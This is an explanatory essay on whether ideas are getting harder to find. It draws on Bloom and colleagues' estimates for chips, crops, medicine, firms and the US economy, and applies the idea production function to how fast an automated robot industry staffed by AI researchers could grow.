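# Are ideas getting harder to find in manufacturing and robotics, and would AI research labor change that?

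## What does it mean to say that ideas are getting harder to find?

In growth economics, the claim that ideas are getting harder to find means that a technology needs more and more research to keep improving by the same percentage each year. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) gave the claim its name and gathered the best-known evidence for it, from computer chips, farm crops, medicine and company accounts. The evidence doesn't concern robots, but it is relevant to whether a future industry in which robots build robots, and AI does the research that improves them, would grow at a steady pace or ever faster.

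Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, measure how fast such an industry grows by its robot doubling time, the time it takes to double its stock of robots and other machines. Suppose 1,000 robots, with the factories around them, take a year to build another 1,000. If the technology never changes, the 2,000 robots build 2,000 more the next year, those 4,000 build another 4,000 the year after, and the doubling time stays at one year as long as materials and energy last. Now suppose engineers find a design that takes half as much machine time and material to build. The same factories can then produce robots twice as fast, and the doubling time falls to six months. Halving the machine time and material again would cut it to three months.

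Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to calculate that a fully automated economy using the production methods of 2017 could double its output roughly once a year. For comparison, Davidson and Hadshar give six years for the latest doubling of the world's robot stock, and Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* gives about three years for a doubling of yearly robot production. As Binder notes, the one-year figure doesn't depend on whether ideas are getting harder to find, because the calculation assumes no research. But Binder expects the assumption of fixed technology to fail within a few doublings, and from then on the doubling time depends on how fast designs improve.

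### Designs, effort and research productivity

In this literature, an idea is a design or recipe that any number of people can use at once. Charles Jones, the Stanford economist behind most of the mathematics below, gives the example of a computer chip in *Growth and Ideas* (2004). Once a team has designed the chip, any number of factories can use the design. To double its output of chips, a company needs a second factory, workforce and supply of materials, but it can reuse the same design. If it also finds a better design, output more than doubles. A cheaper way to build robots likewise lowers the cost of every robot in every factory, so the same idea is worth more to a larger industry.

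Economists summarize the state of a technology in one number, the technology level, A: how much the technology delivers per unit of input. For chips, A might be the number of transistors on a chip. For the question about robots, it is the number of robots that a unit of capital can build in a given time. For a whole economy it is total factor productivity (TFP), the output from a combined unit of labor and capital. Bloom and colleagues then split the growth of A into two parts:

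growth rate of A = research productivity × research effort

Research effort is spending on research divided by the wage of skilled workers. A company that spends $10 billion where such workers earn $100,000 a year has an effort of 100,000 "effective researchers", even if much of the money goes on laboratory equipment. Wages rise as an economy gets richer, so the same number of researchers costs more every decade. If effort were measured in dollars, research productivity would appear to fall even where nothing had become harder to discover. Dividing by wages also partly corrects for talent, because a less able researcher usually earns less and so adds less to the total.

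The definition is hard to apply when software does the research, because AI models aren't paid wages. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) deals with this by averaging the growth of human labor, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running the AI models, weighting each by its share of spending.

Research productivity is the yearly percentage improvement divided by the research effort. The equation "improvement equals research productivity times effort" is therefore true by definition, and it explains nothing without a theory of how research productivity behaves.

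For years, most growth economists assumed that research productivity is constant, an idea that goes back to a 1990 paper by Paul Romer. Under this assumption, a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing forever at, for example, 2% a year, and twice as many researchers would give 4%. Romer acknowledged choosing his formula partly for convenience. Jason Crawford's essay *Draft for comment*, a history of the debate, quotes his remark that exponential growth "is more like an assumption than a result of the model."

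Data from the 20th century contradicted the assumption. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, pointed out that the number of American scientists and engineers in research had grown from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million by 1987. By Romer's formula, growth should have become about five times as fast, but it had sped up nowhere near that much.

### The idea production function

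Jones kept the general form of Romer's equation and loosened it. In today's notation, with R for research effort and the units chosen so that no further constant is necessary:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ

The left-hand side is the amount by which the technology level rises per unit of time. Dividing both sides by A turns it into a percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

Economists call this an idea production function because it treats new ideas as the output of research, just as cars are the output of a car factory.

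The diminishing-returns parameter, β, sets how fast research productivity falls as the technology improves. If λ is 1, research productivity is A^(−β), so each doubling of the technology level, A, divides it by 2^β. Research productivity therefore stays constant if β is 0, which is Romer's case, halves with each doubling if β is 1, and falls to an eighth if β is 3.

When β is below 1, adding another 1% gets harder for researchers, but adding another unit (another thousand transistors, say) gets easier because earlier discoveries help them. When β is above 1, each new unit also takes more work than the last. Jones compares this case to fishing in a pond that holds only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder.

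The parallel-research exponent, λ, measures how much progress increases when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress that year. If λ is 0.75, they make about 1.7 times as much, and if it is 0.5, about 1.4 times, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main results. They argue that wages already correct for lower average talent, that a lower λ would change how much research productivity declines but not whether it does, and that duplication should matter less when a research workforce grows gradually than when it doubles within a year. They also note that economists don't agree on the right value. These are decent reasons for a study of past decades, but the argument from gradual growth doesn't carry over to AI, because a company that can copy an AI researcher may well multiply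 its research workforce in a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which applies the same function to AI research labor, considers a λ of three-quarters as well as 1.

Dividing λ by β gives the returns to research, r. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, show why this ratio is easier to measure than either of its parts. Suppose a technology grows at a steady percentage rate while research effort also grows at a steady rate. For R^λ × A^(−β) to stay constant, the rise in R^λ must exactly cancel the fall in A^(−β). That requires

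λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A

and therefore

r = λ / β = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

r is the number of times the technology level doubles for each doubling of research effort. When λ is 1, β is 1/r, or the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of the technology level.

β can vary widely, as two examples show with round numbers close to what Bloom and colleagues measured for chips and for the US economy. If effort grows by 7% a year and the technology improves by 35%, β is 7/35, or 0.2. Effort doubles about every ten years and the technology about every two, so it doubles five times for each doubling of effort. If effort grows by 5% a year and the technology improves by 1.5%, β is 5/1.5, or a little over 3.3, and each doubling of effort produces less than a third of a doubling of the technology.

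| β (with λ = 1) | Returns to research, r | Effort that keeps percentage growth steady once the technology level has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | same as before |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.15 times as much |
| 1 | 1 | 2 times as much |
| 3.3 | 0.3 | 10 times as much |

If effort stays fixed instead of growing, the right-hand column also gives the factor by which each doubling of the technology takes longer than the one before.

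β is different from the yearly decline in research productivity. Research productivity falls by 7% a year in the first example, chips, and by 5% in the second, so chips look like the harder field if we compare only yearly declines. This puzzled Bloom and colleagues at first. Their explanation is that chips improved far more in the same time. Chip research loses very little productivity each time the technology doubles, but the doublings come so often that the yearly loss is large. They come so often because demand for better chips has paid for rapidly growing research.

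Erdil and colleagues recommend dividing one growth rate by the other for rough estimates, but warn that this can mislead when λ is small. The shortcut is exact only in steady growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies it to present-day AI research, with the caveat that it probably won't hold if AI systems that improve AI move progress away from steady growth. An automated robot industry would raise the same worry, since the main interest is in what happens when growth stops being steady.

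Measuring research effort can be harder still. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the price of artificial light among their cases, but gave up because they couldn't construct a research series covering all the technologies that had lowered it, including generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Research effort on robots looks at least as hard to measure, because it spans motors, batteries, sensors and chips.

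β also depends on how A is measured. The number of transistors on a chip's whole area grows by about 35% a year, while the number along one edge grows by about 17.5%. With the same 7% growth in effort, β is 0.2 by the first measure and 0.4 by the second, for the same chips. So a β means little without the unit of A. For the robot doubling time, that unit has to be robots built per unit of capital, because the doubling time is inversely proportional to that number.

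### Slower, costlier or finished?

The claim that progress takes more effort is often confused with the claims that it has slowed or that it will stop. Bloom and colleagues make only the first claim. Chip density kept doubling about every two years over the period they studied, while the research effort behind it rose eighteenfold. They take no position on whether American productivity growth has slowed for good since the early 2000s, but add that a real slowdown would strengthen their case, since more research would then be producing less growth. Slower progress doesn't necessarily mean that ideas are harder to find. If a country halved its research budget, its progress would slow even if Romer's formula were exactly right.

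News coverage tends to go straight to the last claim. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported the eighteenfold figure for chips and concluded, "In other words, we're running out of ideas." But the industry was still improving its chips by 35% a year, and it would have stopped if it had run out of ideas.

In Jones's model, progress slows but never stops if research effort stops growing. Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* illustrates this with a staircase of technology in which each step takes twice as many inventor-years as the one below. If the number of inventors doubles every century, civilization climbs one step per century indefinitely. If the number stays fixed, the next step takes two centuries, the one after that four, and so on. For progress to end, the model would need a ceiling on A, which its equation doesn't contain. Physics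 may well impose such a ceiling on robots, but that requires separate evidence.

The model predicts that steady progress depends on growing effort. Bloom and colleagues call this the "Red Queen" prediction, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. If research effort grows more slowly, technology eventually does too. Crawford is more hopeful, arguing that ideas get harder to find but people also get better at finding them, with more researchers and better tools, and that growth depends on the balance. If difficulty were the only force, Crawford observes, progress should have been fastest in prehistory, when nobody had yet picked any of the easy ideas. This seems right, so a β above 0 is not enough to determine whether an automated industry's designs will keep improving at the same rate. That also depends on how fast its research effort grows,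 which AI researchers could change a great deal.

### Why percentages?

Everything so far measures progress in percentages, which not everyone accepts. The economist Brad DeLong (2017), in *Should-Read*, granted that ideas were becoming harder to find by the paper's measure, then asked, "But why should that be the benchmark?" Crawford uses a sales team to show why the measure is odd. Suppose a company doubles its sales in a year, with five salespeople selling $1 million each. The next year it has ten salespeople, still selling $1 million each, so sales double again. If sales productivity is defined as percentage growth per salesperson, it has halved, even though each person sells as much as before.

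Bloom and colleagues concede part of this. They define an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage, but they call this definition a convenience and say that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They use it mainly because the growth models they wanted to test make their prediction in percentages. A large family of models assumes that research productivity is constant in this sense, which implies that a permanent research subsidy raises the growth rate permanently. If research productivity isn't constant, those models are wrong about the effect of the subsidy. Bloom and colleagues also cite patent statistics for most of the 20th century, which they consider consistent with each idea bringing a proportional gain.

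The answer also depends on what counts as an idea. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) finds that American firms now obtain more patents per unit of research input, but that average firm growth has declined after adjusting for the growth of patents. If an idea is a patentable invention, ideas have not become harder to find. Bloom and colleagues measure growth per unit of research instead. That is also the quantity that would matter to a robot industry, because patents that leave the cost of a robot unchanged would not shorten the industry's doubling time.

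How much DeLong's question matters depends on β. It matters enormously for chips. With a β of 0.2, a unit of research effort in 2014 added over a hundred thousand times as many transistors to a chip as in 1971, even though the percentage increase was much smaller. The question matters less for the US economy because, as Jones notes in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), a β of about 3 makes even equal absolute increases in productivity harder to achieve.

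Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) take DeLong's point further in *Is Growth Additive?* (this Jones is Callum Jones, of the Federal Reserve Board). They tested whether American TFP since 1890 has grown by a constant percentage or a constant amount each year, and the constant amount fit the data clearly better. If TFP is set to 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.025 every year since, which was 2.5% growth at the start but only about 1% after 60 years. In a panel of 23 countries, ten-year forecasts that assumed a constant percentage had errors 30% to 60% larger than those that assumed a constant amount. However, Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that the size of the annual increase changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930.

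The 2026 paper interprets its result as suggesting a β close to 1 for the economy as a whole. That follows if the true amount of research effort has stayed roughly level. But measured effort has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, and if that figure is even roughly right, each equal step now takes more research effort and β is well above 1. The paper argues that formal research spending captures only a fraction of innovative activity. Whether β is closer to 1 or 3 therefore depends largely on how much innovation happens outside research budgets, which nobody has measured well.

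Percentages are the natural scale for the robot doubling time, whatever the right scale is for human welfare. Cutting the cost of a robot from $100,000 to $50,000 halves the doubling time, and so does cutting it from $10,000 to $5,000. Taking $5,000 off the cost of the $100,000 robot shortens the doubling time by only a twentieth.

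## What have chips, crops and whole economies shown?

Bloom and colleagues published the final version of their paper in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. To include a technology, they needed matching records of how fast it had improved and of the research behind the improvement. Besides artificial light, they considered the internal combustion engine, airplane speed, solar panel efficiency and the cost of sequencing a human genome, but they left all of these out because they couldn't measure the research. Solar power and genome sequencing have both become cheaper very quickly, so leaving them out may make ideas look somewhat harder to find than they are across all technologies.

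"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates β from the decline in research productivity. If λ is 1, research productivity falls by about β percent whenever the technology level rises by 1 percent, so β is the yearly decline divided by the yearly improvement. This method doesn't require steady growth, unlike dividing the growth of research effort by the growth of the technology. The two methods give the same answer for chips, where progress was steady, but not for corn, where it slowed.

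### Chips

Bloom and colleagues measure progress in chips by transistor density, which they assume grew by 35% every year. That is the rate implied by Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by adding up the R&D spending of about 30 chip companies, including Intel, Texas Instruments and Motorola, and of 11 companies that make chip-making equipment. Some of these companies also made many other things, so the researchers used the share of a company's patents that concerned semiconductors to estimate how much of its R&D went into chips. They were especially careful to include companies from the 1970s, even those that have since disappeared, such as Fairchild, because leaving out an early company would make early effort look too small and its later growth too large.

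By this count, research effort rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014. Assuming constant density growth, research productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

The size of the decline depends heavily on what counts as chip research. The decline is 8-fold under a narrower definition and 26-fold under a broader one that gives less weight to conglomerates. For Intel alone it is 347-fold, but Intel was only three years old in 1971, so its research started from almost nothing.

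β is low in every case, despite the wide spread in these figures, because density doubled about 21 times over the period. Dividing each yearly decline by 35% gives a β of 0.14 for the narrow definition, 0.22 for the broad one and 0.39 for Intel alone, compared with a baseline of 0.2.

Bloom and colleagues also measured the chip industry's progress by its TFP instead of by density. TFP is closer to what the robot doubling time depends on, because it counts the labor and machinery that production uses up. From 1975 to 2011, research productivity by this measure fell between 5-fold and 13-fold, depending on whose research they included. The 13-fold decline is 6.1% a year. If TFP grew by 15% a year, for example, β would be about 0.4 instead of 0.2.

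The blog Nintil reworked the chip data because its author suspected that one badly run company might explain the result. Intel spent far more on research than any other company in the sample. Its R&D spending rose 6.7-fold from 1996 to 2015, compared with 2.4-fold at its rival AMD. AMD's processors later improved much faster than Intel's. The sample also includes companies such as Broadcom and Analog Devices, which may never have made a chip dense enough to count toward Moore's law.

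Nintil looked only at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes AMD's chips, and the equipment suppliers. Their combined spending rose 15-fold from 1995 to 2015, and their research effort rose about 8-fold after adjusting for wages. Nintil concluded that no plausible way of dividing up the data makes research productivity constant. This is fairly convincing because the analysis set out to find one.

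The same numbers give a rough check on β. Effort rose 8-fold, which is three doublings, and density doubled about ten times in those 20 years if Moore's law held. That makes r about 3.3 and β about 0.3, so progress may have been somewhat harder in the later decades than on average since 1971.

### Crops and medicine

The crop data cover corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat in the United States from 1969 to 2009. Bloom and colleagues measure progress by yield per acre, which has roughly doubled since 1960. They prefer it to yield per farmer because a farmer's output also depends on tractors and satellite navigation, and their research figures don't include work on those technologies.

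A narrow measure of research effort counts public and private research on seeds, such as cross-breeding, genetic modification and insect resistance. A broader measure adds research on crop protection, mainly better herbicides and pesticides.

Seed research on corn rose 23-fold, about as much as research on chips, but research productivity fell 52-fold. Productivity fell by more than effort rose because the growth rate of corn yields also dropped by more than half (52/23 is about 2.3). For soybeans, effort rose by the same factor as for corn and research productivity fell 19-fold, so yield growth sped up slightly. For wheat, effort rose 6-fold and research productivity fell 11.7-fold, so yield growth slowed, as it did for corn.

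Cotton is the exception. When Bloom and colleagues count only seed research, cotton's research productivity fell by 3.4% a year, but when they add crop protection research, it rose by 1.3% a year. On the broader measure, research effort grew only 1.7-fold over the 40 years, while the growth rate of cotton yields almost tripled. This gives cotton a β of −0.9, which would mean that each improvement made the next one easier. This is weak evidence that cotton differs from other crops, because it is one result out of eight and its sign depends on the definition of research. Still, it shows that research productivity can rise for decades in a mature technology.

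Bloom and colleagues argue that a move onto worse farmland, which could hold yields down even if seeds improved, is unlikely to explain their results. They say that the total area planted with some of these crops has shrunk, and that land would have had to deteriorate implausibly fast. They also find the same pattern within individual states.

For medicine, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress in years of life rather than percentages, because life expectancy has risen by a roughly constant number of years per decade. For cancer and heart disease, it calculates the years of life saved by each decline in mortality by multiplying the share of deaths due to the disease, the years that a person of a given age can still expect to live, and the percentage decline in the disease's death rate. It measures research effort by counting either all scientific publications or only those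 that report clinical trials.

The number of breast cancer trials rose 16-fold, and the years of life saved per trial fell almost 23-fold. For all cancers together, the years saved per publication fell by only a factor of 1.2. The decline for new drugs was in between. Research effort rose about 15-fold from 1970 to 2015, while the number of new drugs approved each year roughly tripled, so approvals per unit of effort fell about 5-fold.

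These results partly answer DeLong's question about why percentages should be the benchmark. Years of life and numbers of drugs are absolute amounts, and each additional year or drug now takes more research too. The results don't give a value for β, because β describes percentage growth.

The productivity of cancer research also rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it declined. Bloom and colleagues take this as a sign that ideas in some fields get easier to find at first and harder later. If that is common, research productivity in a young technology could rise for years in a way that could not be predicted from the record of a mature one.

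### Companies

Case studies may not be typical, so Bloom and colleagues also examined the accounts of US listed companies since 1980. They measured a company's output of ideas by its growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker, because a company with better products or cheaper production usually expands. Research effort was R&D spending divided by wages. They averaged growth over each decade, kept only decades in which the company grew, and required at least two consecutive decades of data.

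Among the 469 companies with three decades of sales data, research effort rose 3.8-fold and research productivity fell 9.2-fold, or 11.1% a year. Among the 149 with four decades of data, research productivity fell 40-fold. Companies varied a lot. In the three-decade group, research productivity rose for 12% of companies and stayed roughly constant for only about 4%.

Dropping the decades in which a company shrank could bias the result. When Bloom and colleagues kept those decades and set growth to 1% a year wherever it had been lower, the sample doubled to 986 companies and the decline was 10.3% a year. It is harder to correct for the fact that companies tend to grow fastest when they are small. A company that has gone from $10 million to $1 billion in sales will struggle to repeat that growth, even if its engineers are as inventive as ever. Some of the decline in company accounts probably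 comes from companies getting older and larger.

The 2020 version of the paper adds data from the US Census of Manufacturing, which also covers privately held companies. Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity in this data declines by 7.8% a year, or by 6.0% when they count the scientists a company employs instead of dividing its spending by wages. The second estimate is useful because it doesn't depend on the wage adjustment, which all their other estimates for companies and technologies need, except the publication counts in medicine.

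Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, used Census Bureau data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and concluded that ideas are not getting harder to find. They estimated that the effect of additional R&D on a company's TFP had become much stronger. They infer that the results of R&D now go out of date faster, and they also find that technological rivalry between companies has risen sharply.

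The two findings can both be true. A company's research can raise its productivity more than it used to, yet the company may still need more and more research to keep growing if rivals overtake each improvement sooner. Ando and colleagues therefore dispute the explanation of the decline more than the decline itself. The explanation matters for robots because a single owner of the whole industry might avoid much of the loss caused by rivalry but could not fix a shortage of good ideas.

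Boeing and Hünermund (2020) applied the method of Bloom and colleagues to panels of companies in Germany and China and found declining research productivity in both countries, as Nintil reports. So the decline isn't limited to American companies or accounting. The Chinese result is harder to interpret, because a company catching up with foreign technology may slow down when it has less left to copy, even if new ideas are no harder to find.

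### The whole economy and new product lines

For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues compare TFP growth with investment in what the national accounts call intellectual property products, which are mostly R&D but also include software, books, music and films. They divide this investment by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college.

From the 1930s to the 2000s, research effort rose by a factor of 23 and research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. Slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of two of that fall, and the growth of effort accounts for the rest. Research productivity did rise slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, when TFP growth recovered.

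The published β is 3.1, but the 2017 draft's figure of 3.4 still appears in summaries of the paper. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers a λ of three-quarters, which would lower β to about 2.3 and leave r near 0.32.

Erdil and colleagues reanalyzed the same data with a model that allows for random variation in TFP, and estimated r at about 0.25. Assuming that λ is positive, the standard error is only about 0.06, so r seems fairly well measured. But the data provide almost no information about β and λ separately. TFP and the number of researchers rose together so closely from 1948 to 2014, with a correlation of 0.974, that the 67 years of data are only about as useful as three independent observations for telling the two parameters apart. Their best estimate of β is 5.4, give or take 2.5. The figure of 3.1 for β depends on the assumption that λ is 1.

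TFP is also an imperfect measure of technology. Erdil and colleagues point out that if it rose partly because people and capital moved to better uses, less of the growth came from ideas and the true r is even lower. The effort figures also leave out foreign research, which American companies use. Including it would probably not change much before the 2000s, because other rich countries expanded their research at a similar rate. From 1981 to 2002, research employment grew 3.2% a year in the United States, 3.7% in the European Union and 3.3% in Japan, according to slides by Bloom and colleagues.

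Bloom and colleagues argue that the official figures would have to have missed an enormous amount of growth to account for the measured decline in research productivity. For research productivity to have stayed constant while effort rose 23-fold, TFP growth would also have had to rise 23-fold, for example from 2% a year to 46%. Even if statisticians had overlooked half a percentage point of growth every year, the decline would be almost as steep.

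The economy-wide data matter mainly because they address an objection to the case studies. Every technology may get harder to improve while growth continues because people keep inventing new ones. Steam power gave way to electricity, and semiconductors and gene editing came later. Someone who studied only steam engines would see research productivity collapse and miss the technologies that followed.

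Bloom and colleagues test this objection by considering an extreme case, in which nobody can improve an existing product and all growth comes from inventing new kinds of product, as in Romer's original model. If new kinds of product were as easy to invent as ever, growth should have sped up as the number of researchers rose, but Jones had already shown in 1995 that it hadn't. The economy's TFP also includes the contribution of new products, so the 41-fold decline already accounts for them.

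Other economists had made nearly the opposite objection to Jones's work in the 1990s, that the economy-wide data were misleading because the number of products keeps rising. If the number of researchers and the number of products both double, each product has as many researchers as before and can keep improving at the same rate. The case studies answer this objection because they measure research on one product at a time, and research effort on corn seeds alone rose 23-fold.

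Bloom and colleagues acknowledge one remaining gap in their argument. Research on new kinds of product might be as productive as ever, while all the extra researchers have gone into improving existing ones. They consider this unlikely, because companies would have to hold research constant in the only area where its productivity wasn't falling. That would be odd for an industry that wanted to grow, although companies might prefer to improve existing products if new kinds are riskier or easier for rivals to copy.

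The possibility of future breakthroughs isn't enough reason to dismiss a β of about 3 when estimating the robot doubling time. The estimate for the economy includes the 20th century's gains from electrification, plastics, computers and the internet.

### Are chips typical?

The table gives the estimates that match the 2020 version of the paper. r is 1/β, assuming λ is 1. "Seeds" means research on seeds only, and "all" adds crop protection.

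| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | −5.1% | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Corn, seeds | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Corn, all | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | −6.2% | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| Soybeans, seeds | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −7.3% | 6.3 | 0.16 |
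| Soybeans, all | 1969–2009 | 7.3-fold | −4.4% | 3.8 | 0.26 |
| Cotton, seeds | 1969–2009 | 10.6-fold | −3.4% | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Cotton, all | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | +1.3% | −0.9 | none |
| Wheat, seeds | 1969–2009 | 6.1-fold | −6.1% | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Wheat, all | 1969–2009 | 2.0-fold | −3.3% | 3.7 | 0.27 |
| Listed companies, sales | three decades | 3.8-fold | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Listed companies, market value | three decades | 3.1-fold | −9.2% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
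| Listed companies, employment | three decades | 4.0-fold | −14.5% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Listed companies, sales per worker | three decades | 1.6-fold | −4.5% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Research effort rose by a similar factor for chips and for corn seeds, and research productivity fell steeply in both. But β is much lower for chips because chip density doubled more than 20 times between 1971 and 2014, while corn yields didn't quite double between 1969 and 2009.

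Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* uses the same point to question whether "harder" is the right word. It counts 25 doublings of chip density since the early 1970s, a 32-million-fold increase, and argues that it is unsurprising for the latest doubling to take 25 times as many researchers as the first. A 25-fold rise is between four and five doublings of effort, so these numbers imply an r a little above 5. The piece accepts Bloom and colleagues' account of how much progress the research produced.

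How fast an automated industry could grow depends heavily on which of these values of β applies. Suppose the number of robots doubles every year, and research effort then doubles once. If robot designs improved with research as chip density did, the technology level would eventually double five times and the doubling time would fall to about 11 days. The doubling time would fall to between nine and ten months with the β of the US economy, and to about 11 months with the β of corn seeds.

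Chips are a poor guide to industry in general. Apart from the doubtful result for cotton, the next-lowest β in the table is 0.9, more than four times that of chips, and it comes from company market values, a very loose measure of technology. Chips are also famous because they improved so much. Bloom and colleagues suggest that airplane speed may have a high β, but few people would choose it as their model of technological progress. Density is an unusual thing to improve because a transistor still works when it is much smaller, while a robot that lifts boxes has to stay strong enough to lift them.

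But the table doesn't show that robots are like corn or the whole economy either. Yield per acre depends on a plant's biology and a fixed area of land, and economy-wide TFP includes haircuts and hospital care, which have little to do with factories. Some manufactured goods have probably had a β well below 3. Solar panels are an obvious candidate, though no one can measure the research behind them.

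### Since 2014

Chip density is no longer improving at the old rate. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025), a paper on carbon nanotube transistors, says the two-year doubling "held for decades" while the cost of each new generation of chips rose faster than exponentially, to $15–20 billion for a leading factory. *Chips in the Flatland* (2026), a review of chips made from sheets of material a few atoms thick, says Moore's law no longer governs the scaling of modern transistors.

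Neither review measures research effort, and nobody seems to have published an update of the 18-fold figure using the same method. Suppose, hypothetically, that density growth slowed from 35% to 20% a year over ten years while research effort kept growing by 7% a year. Research productivity would then fall by between 12% and 13% a year, and β for that decade would be a little under 0.5, more than twice the historical value but still far below the figure for the whole economy.

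The thin-sheet chips are also a current example of a new product line. The first processor of this kind, in 2017, had 115 transistors. At the pace of Moore's law, a successor would have had about 1,840 by 2025. *Chips in the Flatland* reports that two designs have exceeded that number, but that there are too few processors so far to establish a trend. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971. So the new technology is improving at least as fast as silicon once did, but it started at a level silicon passed half a century ago, and it won't increase the density of the best chips until it catches up.

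In *Unpacking the Agricultural Black Box*, Pardey and Alston (2024) examined a century of American farming and found that productivity growth has slowed substantially after a surge in the later part of the 20th century. They measure the productivity of farming as a whole, so their results don't directly extend the yield series for the four crops. If research effort had kept growing, a slowdown would make the decline in research productivity steeper. But one explanation they examine is changes in agricultural R&D itself, and to the extent that productivity growth slowed because research spending did, the slowdown isn't evidence that better crops have become harder to find.

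## Why does research productivity fall, and would the causes bind AI researchers?

Every estimate of β so far comes from human research. If research productivity fell because good designs are scarce, AI researchers would face the same scarcity. If it fell because people now need more training, or because less able people have become researchers, the estimates may not apply to AI researchers, which a company can copy.

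Data on research and growth aren't enough to distinguish these causes. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas*, an essay about the work of Bloom and colleagues, compares the economy to a car that burns more fuel every year but accelerates no faster. The engine may be wearing out or the road may have turned uphill, and the driver can't tell which without looking. In the growth equations, the decline in research productivity could mean that ideas are harder to find, that extra researchers add less, or that ideas raise output by less. Bloom and colleagues assume that twice as many researchers find ideas twice as fast and that ideas raise output as much as ever, so they attribute the whole decline to ideas getting harder to find, which they measure with β.

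### Fishing out

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, set out to explain why American research employment had risen sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. Kortum models research as a search in which each new idea is a random draw from a fixed distribution of possible techniques. Producers use only the best technique found so far.

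Suppose engineers test robot designs at random and score each one by how many robots a factory could build with it. Each design tested so far is equally likely to be the best, so the second has a one in two chance of beating the first, the 11th has a one in 11 chance of setting a record, and the 1,001st has a one in 1,001 chance. Counting the first design as a record, the first 10 tests produce about 3 records on average, the first 100 about 5, and the first 1,000 between 7 and 8. Charles Jones (2022) proves in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that, for practically any distribution of scores, the chance of the next test setting a record after K tests is about 1/K.

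The shape of the distribution determines how much better each record is than the last. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), the working paper behind the 1997 article, shows that a constant flow of patents can produce steady percentage growth only if the best designs follow a Pareto distribution. In that distribution, the share of designs above a given score falls by the same factor every time the score doubles. If that factor is 8 and the engineers now need 1,000 tests to beat their best design, they will need 8,000 once the best design is twice as good. On average, each new record will still improve on the previous one by the same percentage.

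Doubling the technology level that a new design must beat divides the share of designs that succeed by 2^β, where β is the diminishing-returns parameter from the idea production function. If each researcher tests one design per day, the chance that a test beats the current technology level, A, is proportional to A^(−β), and each success raises A by the same percentage on average. The growth rate is therefore proportional to R × A^(−β), where R is the number of researchers, which is the idea production function with λ set to 1. Doubling the target reduces the share of designs that reach it by only 13% if β is 0.2, as for chip density, but divides it by more than 8 if β is 3.1, as for the US economy.

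In Kortum's model, companies keep paying for the extra tests because economic growth makes each successful design more valuable. An expanding robot industry would have the same incentive.

The main weakness of the model is that the distribution never changes. This is a serious problem because nobody could have drawn the design for a smartphone in 1900, however many designs they tested. Kortum said he left out spillovers, in which one discovery makes others easier, to keep the model simple. If every discovery improved all later draws in proportion, a fixed number of researchers could sustain steady growth and β would be 0.

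Charles Jones replies that the order of discovery can explain the smartphone even if the set of possible technologies never changes. New ideas are often combinations of old ones. Gutenberg's printing press, for example, combined movable type, paper, ink, better metallurgy and a wine press. Ten ingredients can be combined in 1,024 ways, 20 in about a million, and 30 in about a billion. When Paul Romer presented calculations like these at a seminar, the economist George Akerlof reportedly compared most of the combinations to chicken ice cream, suggesting that they would be useless.

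Jones therefore assumes that excellent combinations are much rarer than in a Pareto distribution. In the simplest version, the best recipe improves by the same amount, on average, each time the number of recipes doubles. Each new ingredient doubles that number, so the 31st ingredient improves the best recipe no more than the 11th did, even though the 31st adds about a billion recipes and the 11th added about a thousand. For technology to grow by a constant percentage, the number of ingredients that researchers have explored must do the same, which in the model takes a growing number of researchers. Research productivity therefore falls in the model even though the number of possible combinations is astronomical.

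Patent records support the emphasis on combinations. Jones cites work by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, who found that the share of American patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from 50% in the 1800s to over 75% in recent decades. Fort and colleagues cite research by Teng, who reports that chemists in the drug industry discover new functional groups of molecules less often than they used to, but that new drugs combining known groups have made up for the decline. So a field may keep improving for some time after its basic discoveries have slowed.

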